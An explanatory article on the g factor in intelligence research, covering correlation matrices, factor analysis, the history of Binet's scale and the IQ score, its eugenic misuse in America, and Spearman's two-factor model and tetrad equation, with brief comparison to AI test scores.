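# General and specific intelligence: the g factor, its rivals, and the comparison with machine intelligence

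## Test scores, correlations and factors

The g factor (g for "general") is a quantity that psychologists calculate from people's scores on mental tests. It summarises the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test, such as vocabulary, to do well on very different ones, such as arithmetic or mentally rotating shapes. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, reported this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a single general ability. Rivals soon proposed several abilities instead, and a few argued that the same pattern would appear without any general ability. Psychologists still disagree about this. Since about 2023, researchers have also been running the same calculations on the test scores of AI models.

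Doing well on many different tasks may reflect one ability, several abilities, or none, in which case "ability" is only a convenient name for scores that correlate for other reasons.

### From scores to correlations

A test battery is a set of tests that the same people take. Here are invented scores for six people on a battery of four tests.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation | Digit memory |
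|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Ben | 14 | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| Cleo | 13 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Dan | 11 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Eva | 10 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Finn | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

Ben scores above average on all four tests, and Finn scores below average on all four. The others have mixed results. Ana, for example, has the largest vocabulary and the best memory for digits but is slightly below average at mental rotation.

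A correlation (r) is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 they rise in perfect step, at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises, and at 0 they show no tendency either way. The correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic depends on each person's distance from the average on one test multiplied by their distance on the other. Ana is 4 points above average on vocabulary and 2 above on arithmetic, so she contributes 8. Cleo is 1 above and 2 below, so she contributes −2. The six products add up to 25. The largest total possible for scores with this much spread is 42, so r is 25 divided by 42, or about 0.60.

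Doing this for every pair of tests produces a correlation matrix:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | | | |
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 1 | | |
| Mental rotation | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1 | |
| Digit memory | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 |

All six correlations are positive, and they average 0.48. Adding five points to everybody's arithmetic score would not change the matrix, because the calculation uses only each score's distance from the average. Correlations therefore don't measure how good anyone is at a task.

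Six people are far too few for a real study, because one unusual score can change the result a lot. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) cites a survey of 98 articles on the structure of ability, in which about two-thirds of the studies tested 200 people or more.

### Reliability

Some of the differences between scores are noise, caused by things like lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep. *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014) describes how Spearman split each observed score into a true score and an error. A test's reliability is its consistency, defined as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. Variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ, is their average squared distance from the mean. True scores can't be observed, so testers estimate reliability by giving the same people two parallel versions of a test and correlating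 the results.

*Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports a comparison in which 186 people aged 16 to 90 took both the 2008 and 2024 editions of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), a widely used IQ test, about four weeks apart on average. Their overall scores correlated at 0.92. The correlation over a lifetime is weaker but still considerable. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, give a figure of 0.6 to 0.7 between intelligence test scores at age 11 and at about 80. Measurement error and real changes in intelligence both lower that figure.

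Unreliability matters because noise drags correlations towards zero. Two tests may tap exactly the same thing and still correlate poorly if both measure it badly. The standard correction is

r (corrected) = r (observed) / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If two tests correlate at 0.48 and each has a reliability of 0.8, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to 0.60. If either reliability estimate is too low, the correction will make the true relation look stronger than it is.

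### The positive manifold

Real test batteries look much like the invented one. Their scores all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. One might have expected some negative correlations, with good readers tending to be poor at arithmetic, because time spent on words leaves less time for numbers.

The average correlation between a wide range of tests is usually about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *If you are good at one intelligence task*, gave each of a large group of volunteers a few tests chosen at random from a set of 62. Of the 1,891 possible pairs of tests, 98% correlated positively, and the average over all pairs was similar to the usual figure, at 0.41. Even the test least correlated with the others had an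 average correlation of 0.18 with them. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, a much smaller study of 217 adults in Ecuador, reports that all 55 correlations among 11 tests were positive.

The largest body of evidence comes from the American psychologist John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 400 datasets from the twentieth century. According to Deary and colleagues, he found positive correlations in every one, including the data of researchers who had said they found no general factor. This summary slightly overstates how consistent the data are. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, points out that archived matrices often contain low, zero and negative correlations, and it suggests removing the items responsible from later versions of a test. But a tester who removes whatever fails to correlate will end up with a battery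 in which everything correlates. Still, the exceptions tend to be weak (the negative correlations in the 62-test study averaged only 0.07 in size), and selection of this kind could hardly produce averages near 0.5 across such different material. Few researchers dispute the pattern itself, but they disagree about why it exists (Burgoyne et al., 2022).

### Factors, loadings and variance explained

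A factor is an unobserved variable that a researcher infers from correlations and uses to summarise or explain them. A test's loading is the strength of its relation to the factor, which in the simplest case is the correlation between the two. If a single factor is all that a set of tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a textbook chapter, gives an example of six tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first two tests must correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the last two at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Factor analysis starts instead from the correlations and looks for the loadings that would best reproduce them.

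For the four invented tests, the best single factor has loadings of 0.72 on vocabulary, 0.78 on arithmetic, 0.57 on mental rotation and 0.72 on digit memory. The fit is decent but imperfect. The loadings imply a correlation of 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic, compared with 0.60 in the scores, and one of 0.41 between vocabulary and rotation, compared with 0.33. Such gaps mean nothing with six people, but in a large sample they would be a reason to look for more factors.

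Every test in a battery loads on a general factor, and g is the general factor in human test scores. A group factor is common to some of the tests but not all: add a reading test to the battery and it will probably correlate with vocabulary more highly than g alone would predict, which is evidence of a verbal factor. A specific factor belongs to one test only. Put together, these make up a score:

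score = (loading × g) + (loading × group factor) + specific part + error.

A person may do well on a vocabulary test because she does well on tests generally, is good with words, has a knack for this particular test, or is having a good day.

Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains. The vocabulary loading of 0.72 squares to 0.52, so the factor explains about half of the variance in the six vocabulary scores. The average across the four tests is 49%. For real people, Ilić and Gignac put the general factor at 40 to 50% of the variance, and Deary and colleagues put it at about 40% for a diverse battery and a sample with a wide range of ability. The figure is similar outside rich Western countries. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019) pooled 97 samples with 52,340 people in all, and the first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average.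 The standard deviation across samples was 12.9 points, so 35% or 55% in a single study would not be unusual.

"Explain" is a technical word here. It means that if one knew everybody's standing on the factor, one could predict that share of the differences in their scores. It does not tell us why the scores differ. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* sets out two ways to read g. It may be a real attribute that varies from person to person and causes performance on the tests, or it may be a consequence of that performance, an index computed afterwards. A price index is a consequence in this sense, because it rises when bread and rent go up but does not cause the increases. A correlation matrix with a strong first factor is compatible with either reading.

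### Components and factors

Instead of factor analysis, many studies use principal component analysis, which is simpler. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of their variance as possible. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, calls the procedure purely algebraic, a way to compress the data without assuming anything about where they came from. Factor analysis, by contrast, assumes that each score is the sum of a part shared with other tests and a part unique to that test.

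Principal components have to account for all the variance, including error and whatever is specific to a single test, while factors have to account only for the variance the tests share. Components therefore come out larger. In the textbook example, where the true loadings are known, factor analysis recovers them exactly, and its factor explains 45% of the variance. The first principal component of the same matrix explains 52% and gives the weakest test a loading of 0.50 instead of the true 0.40. For the invented table, the factor explains 49% and the component 61%.

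A simple case shows why the first component explains more variance than a single factor. If n tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value r, the factor explains a share r of the variance and the component explains r + (1 − r)/n. With four tests and r = 0, the component still explains 25%, although the tests have nothing in common. With 62 tests the difference almost disappears, so the 45% that Erceg and colleagues report for their first component is inflated by perhaps one percentage point. Percentages from components therefore deserve more scepticism when the battery is short.

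The distinction matters because researchers do not always keep the two methods apart. In the survey that Major cites, 27 of 55 exploratory analyses took the first component as g. This is probably one reason why quoted figures can exceed 50%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, gives 40 to 60% for the first principal component in human data. The choice of method matters much less for ranking people. Major describes an earlier comparison in which g scores from different methods correlated at between 0.93 and 0.999, and *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* notes that the two methods often give similar results in practice. Major concludes that with too few tests, the general factor is too rough an estimate of g for theoretical work, and that using principal components makes the estimate worse.

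### Two meanings of "general intelligence"

All these numbers describe differences among the members of a population. Ana alone has two scores, but no correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic. If all six people had scored exactly the same, there would be no variance and no factor to find, however able they were. For the same reason, abilities that everybody has don't show up in the results. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, point out that test designers cut the very easy and very hard questions, because a question that everyone passes or everyone fails cannot separate one person from another. Correlations also usually shrink when only the pupils of a selective school are tested, because those pupils differ less from one another. *Beyond Structure and Change* raises the separate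 question, in relation to intellectual development, of whether a factor found across people corresponds to anything inside one person's mind.

"General intelligence" can mean a pattern of correlations (the positive manifold) and the factor that summarises it. In everyday speech, and in most talk of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), it means a wide range of abilities in one person or machine. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress this distinction, writing that the g factor is a feature of the population sample and does not measure how general any individual is.

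A group's test scores can show a strong general factor without its members being versatile, and the reverse is also possible. If a hundred pocket calculators of varying quality were tested on addition, division and square roots, the good ones would do better on everything. The scores would show a very strong general factor, though none of the calculators could read a sentence. In contrast, a hundred people might all be able to read, cook, drive and keep accounts, with each person a little better at some of these and correspondingly worse at others. All of them are versatile, but if they have the same total score and the four skills vary equally, the correlations between the skills will average −0.33.

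The same ambiguity arises in studies of AI. Ilić and Gignac note that computer scientists commonly use AGI to mean human-level ability, whereas Gignac and a colleague had earlier proposed reserving the term for a positive manifold in the scores of AI systems, which could occur at any level of ability. Ilić and Gignac used "artificial general ability" for their own study, partly because they were unsure whether the models' test results showed intelligence or only achievement.

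## Binet's scale and the making of the IQ score, 1905 to 1939

The first widely used intelligence test grew out of a problem in French schools. Schooling had become compulsory, and some pupils could not keep up. In October 1904 the Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission to decide how to teach them. The commission ruled that no child should move to a special class without an examination showing that he could not benefit from ordinary lessons, but it did not say what the examiners should ask. Alfred Binet, a psychologist on the commission, and Théodore Simon, a young physician, set out to devise a method for examining the children.

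*The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), an English collection of their papers from 1905 to 1911, describes how unreliable the existing diagnoses were. Doctors sorted children into "idiots", "imbeciles" and "débiles" (the mildest category, "morons" in the American translation). These were technical terms at the time, but doctors had no agreed way of telling the categories apart. One physician described a child who had arrived at an asylum with four certificates, each with a different label.

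In earlier attempts to measure intelligence, Francis Galton in England and James McKeen Cattell in the United States had tested simple abilities such as sharpness of sight and hearing (Minton, 1998, *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level*). By 1901 Cattell and his students had found that these measures were unrelated to academic grades. Binet had argued since the 1890s that an intelligence test must test complex processes such as comprehension and imagination.

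### The scale of 1905

The first Binet-Simon scale had thirty tests in rough order of difficulty. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) allowed about two minutes for each test and twenty minutes for a sitting, so a child took only some of them. In the first test, the examiner moves a lighted match slowly in front of the child to see whether the child's eyes follow it. In the fourth, he offers half a bar of chocolate and a cube of white wood of similar size to see whether the child can tell by sight which is food.

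In the harder tests, the child has to repeat three digits, say how paper differs from cardboard, or put five identical-looking boxes in order of weight. In a puzzle near the end, the child has to work out what time it would be if the two hands of a clock showing twenty past six changed places (about half past four). In the last test, the child has to explain the difference between esteem and affection.

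Binet varied the tests to cover a wide field quickly, and he left out reading and writing to separate intelligence from schooling. He also paid attention to how a child failed. If a child heard "3, 0, 8" and answered "2, 3, 4, 5", Binet considered that a worse mistake than forgetting a digit, because he took absurd answers as evidence of poor judgment.

Binet put judgment at the centre of intelligence. He called it the fundamental faculty, and used good sense, initiative and the ability to adapt to circumstances as other names for it. He thought sharp senses mattered little in comparison, since Helen Keller was deaf and blind and very intelligent. He also treated memory as separate from judgment. At the time he was observing a girl whose memory was far better than his own but who was, by his standards, a classic case of imbecility. Her case shows that one person can have a good memory and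 poor judgment, but not that the two are unrelated across people. In most test batteries, memory scores correlate positively with the other scores.

Binet also noticed what he called partial aptitudes. Some children with very low general levels had a good musical memory and a repertoire of songs, and others had mechanical ability. He expected that careful examination would find many more such cases, but he left them for later work. The 1905 scale was only for "general intelligence", by which he meant a child's overall level, and he did not claim that this level had a single cause.

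Binet's scale could rank children and compare them with normal children of various ages, which he thought was as good as a measure for practical purposes. He did not claim to measure intelligence as one measures length. Two ten-centimetre sticks laid end to end match a twenty-centimetre stick, but two children's intelligence cannot be added together in this way.

### From mental level to intelligence quotient

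In 1908 Binet and Simon regrouped their tests by age. According to Minton, a test went into the six-year group if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it. A child's level was the highest age at which he failed no more than one test, plus a year for every five tests he passed above that age.

Binet and Simon gave the example of Jean, aged nine. He failed two of the nine-year tests and two of the ten-year tests, which left him at level eight. But he had passed three tests in each group, and these six passes earned him an extra year, raising his level to nine. This bonus rule alone changed his classification from backward to average. Binet and Simon admitted that any such rule was arbitrary and that a different one could give quite different results. They also warned that an examiner had to interpret the answers, and that the scale was not like the weighing machine in a railway station, which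 prints a ticket for anyone who stands on it.

When Binet and Simon tried the scale on 203 Paris schoolchildren, 103 scored at their own age level, 44 above it and 56 below. Only 14 scored two years above or below their age. Cicciola, Foschi and Lombardo note in *Making Up Intelligence Scales* that a lag of two years therefore became the mark of abnormality. Binet wrote of a child's "mental level". American translators changed this to "mental age", which, in Minton's view, suggests an orderly development that Binet had not intended.

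Subtracting one age from the other has an obvious drawback, because two years is a much larger share of a young child's life. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing instead:

intelligence quotient = mental age / actual age.

A four-year-old with a mental age of two and a twelve-year-old with a mental age of ten are both two years behind, but their quotients are 0.50 and 0.83. Stern explained in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* that he wanted a number that would stay the same for a given person while performance rose with age. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be checked against evidence.

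Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, adopted the quotient in his 1916 revision of the scale, the Stanford-Binet. In its familiar form, the quotient is multiplied by 100 (New World Encyclopedia, *Lewis Terman*). Terman expanded the scale to 90 tests and based the children's levels on about 1,000 schoolchildren, moving tests between age levels until the average child of each age scored close to 100 (Terman, 1916, *The Measurement of Intelligence*).

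He also replaced Binet's rule with credits in months. In one of his examples, a child passes every test up to the six-year level, then five at seven, three at eight, two at nine and one at ten. Each of these eleven tests is worth two months, so the mental age is six years plus 22 months, or 94 months. If the child is 8 years and 8 months old (104 months), the IQ is 94/104 × 100, or about 90.

### Why the quotient fails for adults

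The formula works only if mental age keeps rising along with actual age. Terman thought that performance on the available tests hardly improved after 15 or 16. If he was right, a person who scores 100 at 16 and performs just as well at 32 would then score 50.

Terman got round this by treating every adult as 16 years old. A 60-year-old and an 18-year-old who each have a mental age of 12 then both have an IQ of 12/16 × 100, or 75. But the result depends heavily on the age chosen. If Terman had chosen 14, both would have scored 86.

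The scale also had a problem at the top. A mental age of 25 means nothing if 25-year-olds perform like 16-year-olds, so Terman credited each of the hardest tests with five or six months of mental age, values he described as "in a sense arbitrary". Someone who passed every test reached a mental age of 19½, which was divided by 16 to give an IQ of 122. No adult could score higher, although Terman reported an IQ of 160 for a boy of seven.

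David Wechsler, a psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, published a scale for adults in 1939 that dropped mental age. It compared people with others of their own age. In the form now standard, the calculation is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average for the age group) / standard deviation for the age group,

where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Suppose that 30-year-olds average 50 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10. A 30-year-old with 60 points is one standard deviation above average and has an IQ of 115, higher than about 84% of the age group. If 70-year-olds average 40 points with the same spread, a 70-year-old with the same 60 points has an IQ of 130.

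This "deviation IQ" gives a person's position in a group, which is close to what Binet had said his scale could provide. It kept the name IQ although it is not a quotient. The average is 100 by definition, however able the group is, and the number has no meaning without a comparison group, which is a difficulty for anyone who reports an IQ for an AI model.

### One number for mixed tests

All these formulas start from a total score that mixes very different things. Binet and Simon acknowledged in 1908 that their scale measured intelligence together with knowledge picked up at home, knowledge acquired at school, and vocabulary.

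Binet favored using many tests because chance can distort the result of a single short one. A child may be distracted for a moment or happen to have a trained hand, but such accidents tend to cancel out over many tests. In 1911 he said that one might almost claim that "it matters very little what the tests are so long as they are numerous".

Binet's evidence was a trial in which a colleague, Mlle Giroud, gave schoolchildren some forty questions written for adult patients. She judged only eight or ten of the questions any good for children, but the number of correct answers still rose quite regularly with age, which Binet called the touchstone of a test.

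A rise in scores with age is weak evidence that a test measures a single ability. Children's vocabulary and skill with a pencil both improve as they grow, so a total of the two would rise every year even if they were unrelated among children of the same age. Binet had little interest in checking such relations. He thought that psychologists who correlated one brief test with another had mostly wasted their time, and he assumed that all his tests tended "more or less" in the same direction.

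Terman defended the total on different grounds. He argued that memory can't be tested apart from attention, so Binet had been right to measure their combined effect without working out how much each contributed. Terman checked his individual tests against the scale itself. He divided the children of each age into three groups by IQ and kept a test only if the high group passed it clearly more often than the low group.

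This is a sensible way to remove bad questions. It also guarantees that the surviving tests will agree with the total, so their agreement isn't independent proof that they all measure one thing. Terman saw part of the problem, writing that a test chosen in this way "stands or falls with the scale as a whole". By then Spearman claimed to have the missing theory, which held that pooling tests cancels out what is peculiar to each and leaves the general factor.

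### The scale in America

Henry Goddard directed a research laboratory at a school for "feeble-minded" children in Vineland, New Jersey. When he first read the 1908 scale, he thought it was too simple to work, but he changed his mind after its results matched what the staff already believed about their pupils. He wrote in his introduction to Binet and Simon's papers that by 1916 his laboratory had distributed 22,000 copies of a pamphlet describing the tests and 88,000 record forms.

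Goddard and Terman believed that intelligence was largely inherited and that low intelligence was a major cause of crime and poverty. Terman predicted that testing would bring tens of thousands of people under the "surveillance and protection of society" and lead to "curtailing the reproduction of feeble-mindedness". This was a eugenic programme, an attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children.

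Part of the evidence came from courts and prisons. Terman reports that tests directed by Goddard classed nearly half of 100 young people from the Newark juvenile court as feeble-minded. Yet Terman had found that Binet's scale was too hard at the upper ages, so that an average child of 12 tested at about 11. That fault makes ordinary adolescents look backward.

The other part came from family histories. Goddard traced 480 descendants of a soldier he called Martin Kallikak and a "feeble-minded" girl from a tavern, and classed 143 of them as feeble-minded. He found none among 496 descendants of the same man's marriage to a woman of good family. Terman thought the explanation was clear. But many of these people had died before the Binet scale existed, so nobody could have tested them, and the two branches had lived in very different circumstances. At Binet's request, a Paris school director,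 M. Morlé, compared 30 pupils at a poor school with 30 at a better-off one. Binet reported in 1911 that the gap in mental level was about three-quarters of a year. Nobody can tell from scores alone whether inheritance or upbringing produced such a gap.

All this was far from what Binet had set out to do. In 1905 he had said that the scale described a child's present state, and that he would not offer a prognosis or try to distinguish inborn from acquired backwardness. He wanted special classes to begin with exercises in attention and will, so that pupils would "learn how to learn". He also used the scale to correct doctors who had judged children backward too quickly. Of 25 children in Paris asylums, three were at the normal level for their age and two were a year ahead.

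Cicciola and colleagues draw the same contrast between educational aims in France and Italy and eugenic selection in America. This contrast can be overstated, since Binet and Simon also imagined an ideal city where everyone worked according to their known aptitudes, and they discussed testing army recruits.

In 1917 the psychologist Robert Yerkes led a committee, with Goddard and Terman among its members, that devised two group tests for US Army recruits: Alpha for men who could read English and Beta for those who could not. About 1.7 million men took them. Because the men took the tests in groups, examiners could not watch how each one went wrong, as they had when testing children individually on Binet's scale.

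Converted to Terman's scale, the average white recruit's score gave a mental age of about 13, and some writers concluded that the nation was close to feeble-minded. More likely, Terman's standard for adults was wrong. His figure of 16 for the average adult came from small and unusual groups, and his published distribution for normal adults covered just 62 people, 30 businessmen and 32 high-school pupils.

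Recruits born abroad also scored lower on average, though those who had lived longer in the United States scored higher. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist, nevertheless argued in a 1923 book that the differences between national groups were mainly hereditary, and supporters of immigration restriction cited it. Binet tests were also used in court. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, the evidence against Carrie Buck included a test that put her mental age at nine.

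Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930 and called his own study "without foundation". One of his reasons was that the parts of the Alpha test measured abilities too different to add into a single score.

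## Spearman's general factor and specific factors, 1904 to 1927

Charles Spearman spent more than ten years as an army officer before he took up psychology. He resigned his commission at 34 to study under Wilhelm Wundt in Leipzig, and according to Revelle he was still a graduate student when he published his theory of intelligence.

By 1904, the sensory tests of Galton and Cattell looked like a failure. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, blamed poor measurement. At Columbia University, Cattell's group had found an average correlation of only 0.06 between test scores and grades, but the testers had examined students three at a time and rushed them through 22 tests in 45 minutes, while also recording their nose shape and eye colour. University students are also a selected group, which lowers correlations. Spearman expected a relation to appear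 once researchers measured sensory ability and intelligence carefully and corrected for the remaining errors.

### Village children and schoolboys

Spearman tested sensory discrimination, the ability to tell two nearly identical sensations apart. To test pitch, he plucked two notes on a monochord, a one-stringed instrument, and asked which was higher. He tested light with cards in slightly different shades of grey, and weight with objects that looked alike. When he tested people one at a time, he made the differences smaller until they got only about eight in ten answers right.

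Spearman's first subjects were the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire. He collected three rankings of their intelligence. The first ranked them by cleverness in school. For the second, he asked the oldest girl to rank her schoolmates by "sharpness and common sense out of school". For the third, he asked the second-oldest child to do the same before the two could confer.

He also tested 36 younger children from the village, boys at an expensive preparatory school, and 26 adults. He adjusted the preparatory school boys' examination results for age. For example, a boy who ranked 20th in the examinations but 22nd in age had done two places better than expected.

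| Group | Senses tested | Observed correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 village children | pitch, light, weight | 0.38 (average) |
| Younger village children | pitch | −0.25 |
| 23 preparatory schoolboys | light, weight | 0.13 and 0.12 |
| 33 boys at the same school | pitch | 0.51 (average over four subjects) |

The adults are missing because Spearman had no measure of their intelligence. He attributed the negative result to age, because the older children in that group heard pitch better but got lower ratings. When he removed the influence of age, the correlation became +0.41. He also set aside the weak result for light and weight at the preparatory school, where no master had stayed in the room and some boys were visibly indifferent. These explanations are reasonable, but only two of the four groups supported him without them, and he might have looked less hard for faults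 in the other two if their results had been favorable.

### Correcting for measurement error

In the first group, three senses and three rankings gave nine correlations. They ranged from 0.25 to 0.47, with the average of 0.38 shown above. To correct this average for measurement error, Spearman needed the reliability of both kinds of measurement. The two rankings of common sense correlated at 0.64, which gave him a reliability for those. He had no second measurement of school cleverness or of any of the senses, so he assumed that they were equally reliable:

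0.38 / √(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.59.

Spearman gave the result as 0.60. He also tried a second method, based on the fact that errors partly cancel when rankings are combined. Merging the three rankings of intelligence raised the average correlation from 0.38 to 0.44, and from this rise he calculated that perfect rankings would give 0.54. He adopted the lower figure and adjusted it for age and musical practice, which brought it to 0.58.

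Spearman checked the formula with a shooting experiment. A man and a woman fired at the same series of numbered bands on a target, so each shot was like a measurement with some error. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives 1.01. This is close to the correlation of 1 expected when both people aim at the same bands, even though the woman's shooting was rather wild.

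But Spearman knew that every round in this experiment had the same targets, and he could compare one round with another. He could only guess the reliability of the children's sensory tests. The corrected correlation falls to 0.53 if their true reliability was 0.81, and rises to 0.79 if it was 0.36.

He then used the same formula for something more ambitious. The children's scores on the three senses correlated with one another at only 0.25 on average. Spearman treated them as three poor measurements of a single thing, "general discrimination", which means that anything peculiar to hearing or sight counts as error. He treated the rankings of common sense and cleverness, which correlated at 0.55, as measurements of "general intelligence". The correlation between the two general things was then

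0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) = 1.02.

Spearman reported a correlation of 1.01 between what the senses had in common and what the rankings of intelligence had in common. Two variants of his second method gave about 1.04 and 0.96. He concluded that the correspondence was "not appreciably less than absolute", meaning that the two common elements were the same thing.

Spearman knew that his formula could produce correlations above 1, which are impossible, and he warned that this would happen when supposed repeat measurements were really measuring different things. With 24 children, chance could also easily have made the 0.25 a 0.35, and the answer would then have been 0.87. He put the probable error of the 0.38 (the range within which half of all chance errors should fall) at 0.02. This is much too small, because all nine correlations came from the same children and were not independent.

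### The hierarchy

The table that made the theory famous comes from the preparatory school. It gives the uncorrected correlations for the 22 boys who were taking music lessons. "English" means all the lessons taught in English, including history and geography.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
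| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Spearman noticed that the correlations get smaller as one reads to the right or downwards. The one exception is that maths correlates more highly with music than with pitch, and there are a few ties. Classics has the highest correlation with everything else, even music, and music nearly always has the lowest. Spearman called this arrangement a hierarchy.

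If all the subjects correlate because they depend on one common factor, the subject that depends on it most will correlate most highly with each of the others, and the same order will appear in every row of the correlation table. If each pair correlated for its own reasons, the order could differ between rows. French might correlate most highly with classics, for example, while maths correlated most highly with music.

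After correction, Spearman estimated that classics correlated with general intelligence at 0.99, pitch discrimination at 0.94, French at 0.92, maths at 0.86 and music at 0.70. The lowest figure, 0.44, was for judging weights in the village school. He concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that the rest of each activity is specific to that activity.

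Spearman hoped to put this result to practical use. People complained that marks in Greek syntax could not show whether a man was fit to command troops or govern a province. Spearman thought that one could now measure how well each examination subject reflected general intelligence and stop arguing about it. He even judged a few minutes with the monochord to be almost as good a test as a child's rank in arithmetic. The uncorrected figures are less impressive. In a group of 22 boys, pitch discrimination correlated with the four school subjects at 0.57 on average.

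### The two-factor model

Over the next two decades Spearman and his students in London turned the hierarchy into an exact theory. By the time he published the full account in *The Abilities of Man* (Spearman, 1927), he had given up on the word "intelligence", because fourteen leading psychologists had recently met to define it and almost all had disagreed. He wrote g for the general factor and s for a specific one. He defined g only by where to find it, as whatever all the tests in a table have in common. He compared this to betting on a face-down card, where the bet is definite even though nobody has seen the face.

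To state the model, express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. A person's score on test 1 is then

score₁ = a₁g + b₁s₁.

Here g is the person's standing on the general factor, which is the same for every test, and s₁ is their standing on the factor specific to test 1. The loadings a₁ and b₁ are the weights of the two factors in this test. The model assumes that the s factors are uncorrelated with g and with one another, so a₁² + b₁² = 1, where a₁² is the share of the variance due to g and b₁² is the share due to s₁. The model has no separate term for measurement error, so the s part includes it unless one corrects for it.

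The correlation between two tests is the average, over everybody, of one score multiplied by the other. Multiplying out the scores on tests 1 and 2 gives

a₁a₂g² + a₁b₂gs₂ + b₁a₂s₁g + b₁b₂s₁s₂.

The average of g² is the variance of g, which is 1. The other three products average zero, because their factors are uncorrelated. Only the first term is left, so

r₁₂ = a₁a₂.

Now take four tests. The product r₁₂ × r₃₄ equals a₁a₂ × a₃a₄, and r₁₃ × r₂₄ equals a₁a₃ × a₂a₄. Both are the same four loadings multiplied together, and therefore

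r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄.

Spearman called this the tetrad equation, and the gap between its two sides the tetrad difference. Suppose the four loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6:

| | Loading on g | Variance due to g | Variance due to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.9 | 81% | 19% |
| Test 2 | 0.8 | 64% | 36% |
| Test 3 | 0.7 | 49% | 51% |
| Test 4 | 0.6 | 36% | 64% |

The correlations are r₁₂ = 0.72, r₃₄ = 0.42, r₁₃ = 0.63, r₂₄ = 0.48, r₁₄ = 0.54 and r₂₃ = 0.56. All three ways of pairing the tests give the same product, since 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 each equal 0.3024.

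A researcher can also work backwards from the correlations to the loadings, and so find how strongly a test depends on g without measuring g directly. For test 1, r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of its loading, 0.9.

The schoolboys' correlations come fairly close to the rule. For classics, French, maths and music, the three products are 0.42, 0.40 and 0.42. The products for French, maths, pitch and music differ more, at 0.27, 0.33 and 0.26, but one would expect gaps of that size with 22 boys.

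The model also explains why Binet's mixed scale worked. If ten tests each load 0.6 on g, then g accounts for only 36% of the variance in any one of them. When a tester adds up the ten scores, the g parts vary together and contribute (10 × 0.6)² = 36 units of variance, while the s parts are unrelated and contribute only 10 × 0.64 = 6.4. The share of g in the total is 36 / 42.4, or 85%. Binet was nearly right that the choice of tests hardly matters if there are enough of them, but the s factors must be independent, because ten tests of the same skill would mostly measure that skill.

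### Testing the rule

Tetrad differences are never exactly zero in real data, because every sample contains chance errors. Spearman and the American statistician Karl Holzinger worked out how large the differences should be if chance were their only cause. About half of them should then be smaller than the probable error and half larger, so the median difference should be about the same size as the probable error. These are some of the comparisons in the 1927 book:

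| Data | People | Probable error | Observed median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 mental tests | 37 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| 9 mental tests | 50 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| 5 mental tests | 757 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Height, weight, grip and lung capacity | 477 | 0.010 | 0.103 |

The results for the mental tests fit the theory very closely. The first row alone summarises 3,003 tetrad differences, and Spearman called it one of the most striking matches of theory and observation in psychology. The body measurements in the last row also all correlated positively, but their tetrad differences were ten times too large. A positive manifold therefore doesn't guarantee a hierarchy, and the tetrad equation is a much stricter test than positive correlations alone.

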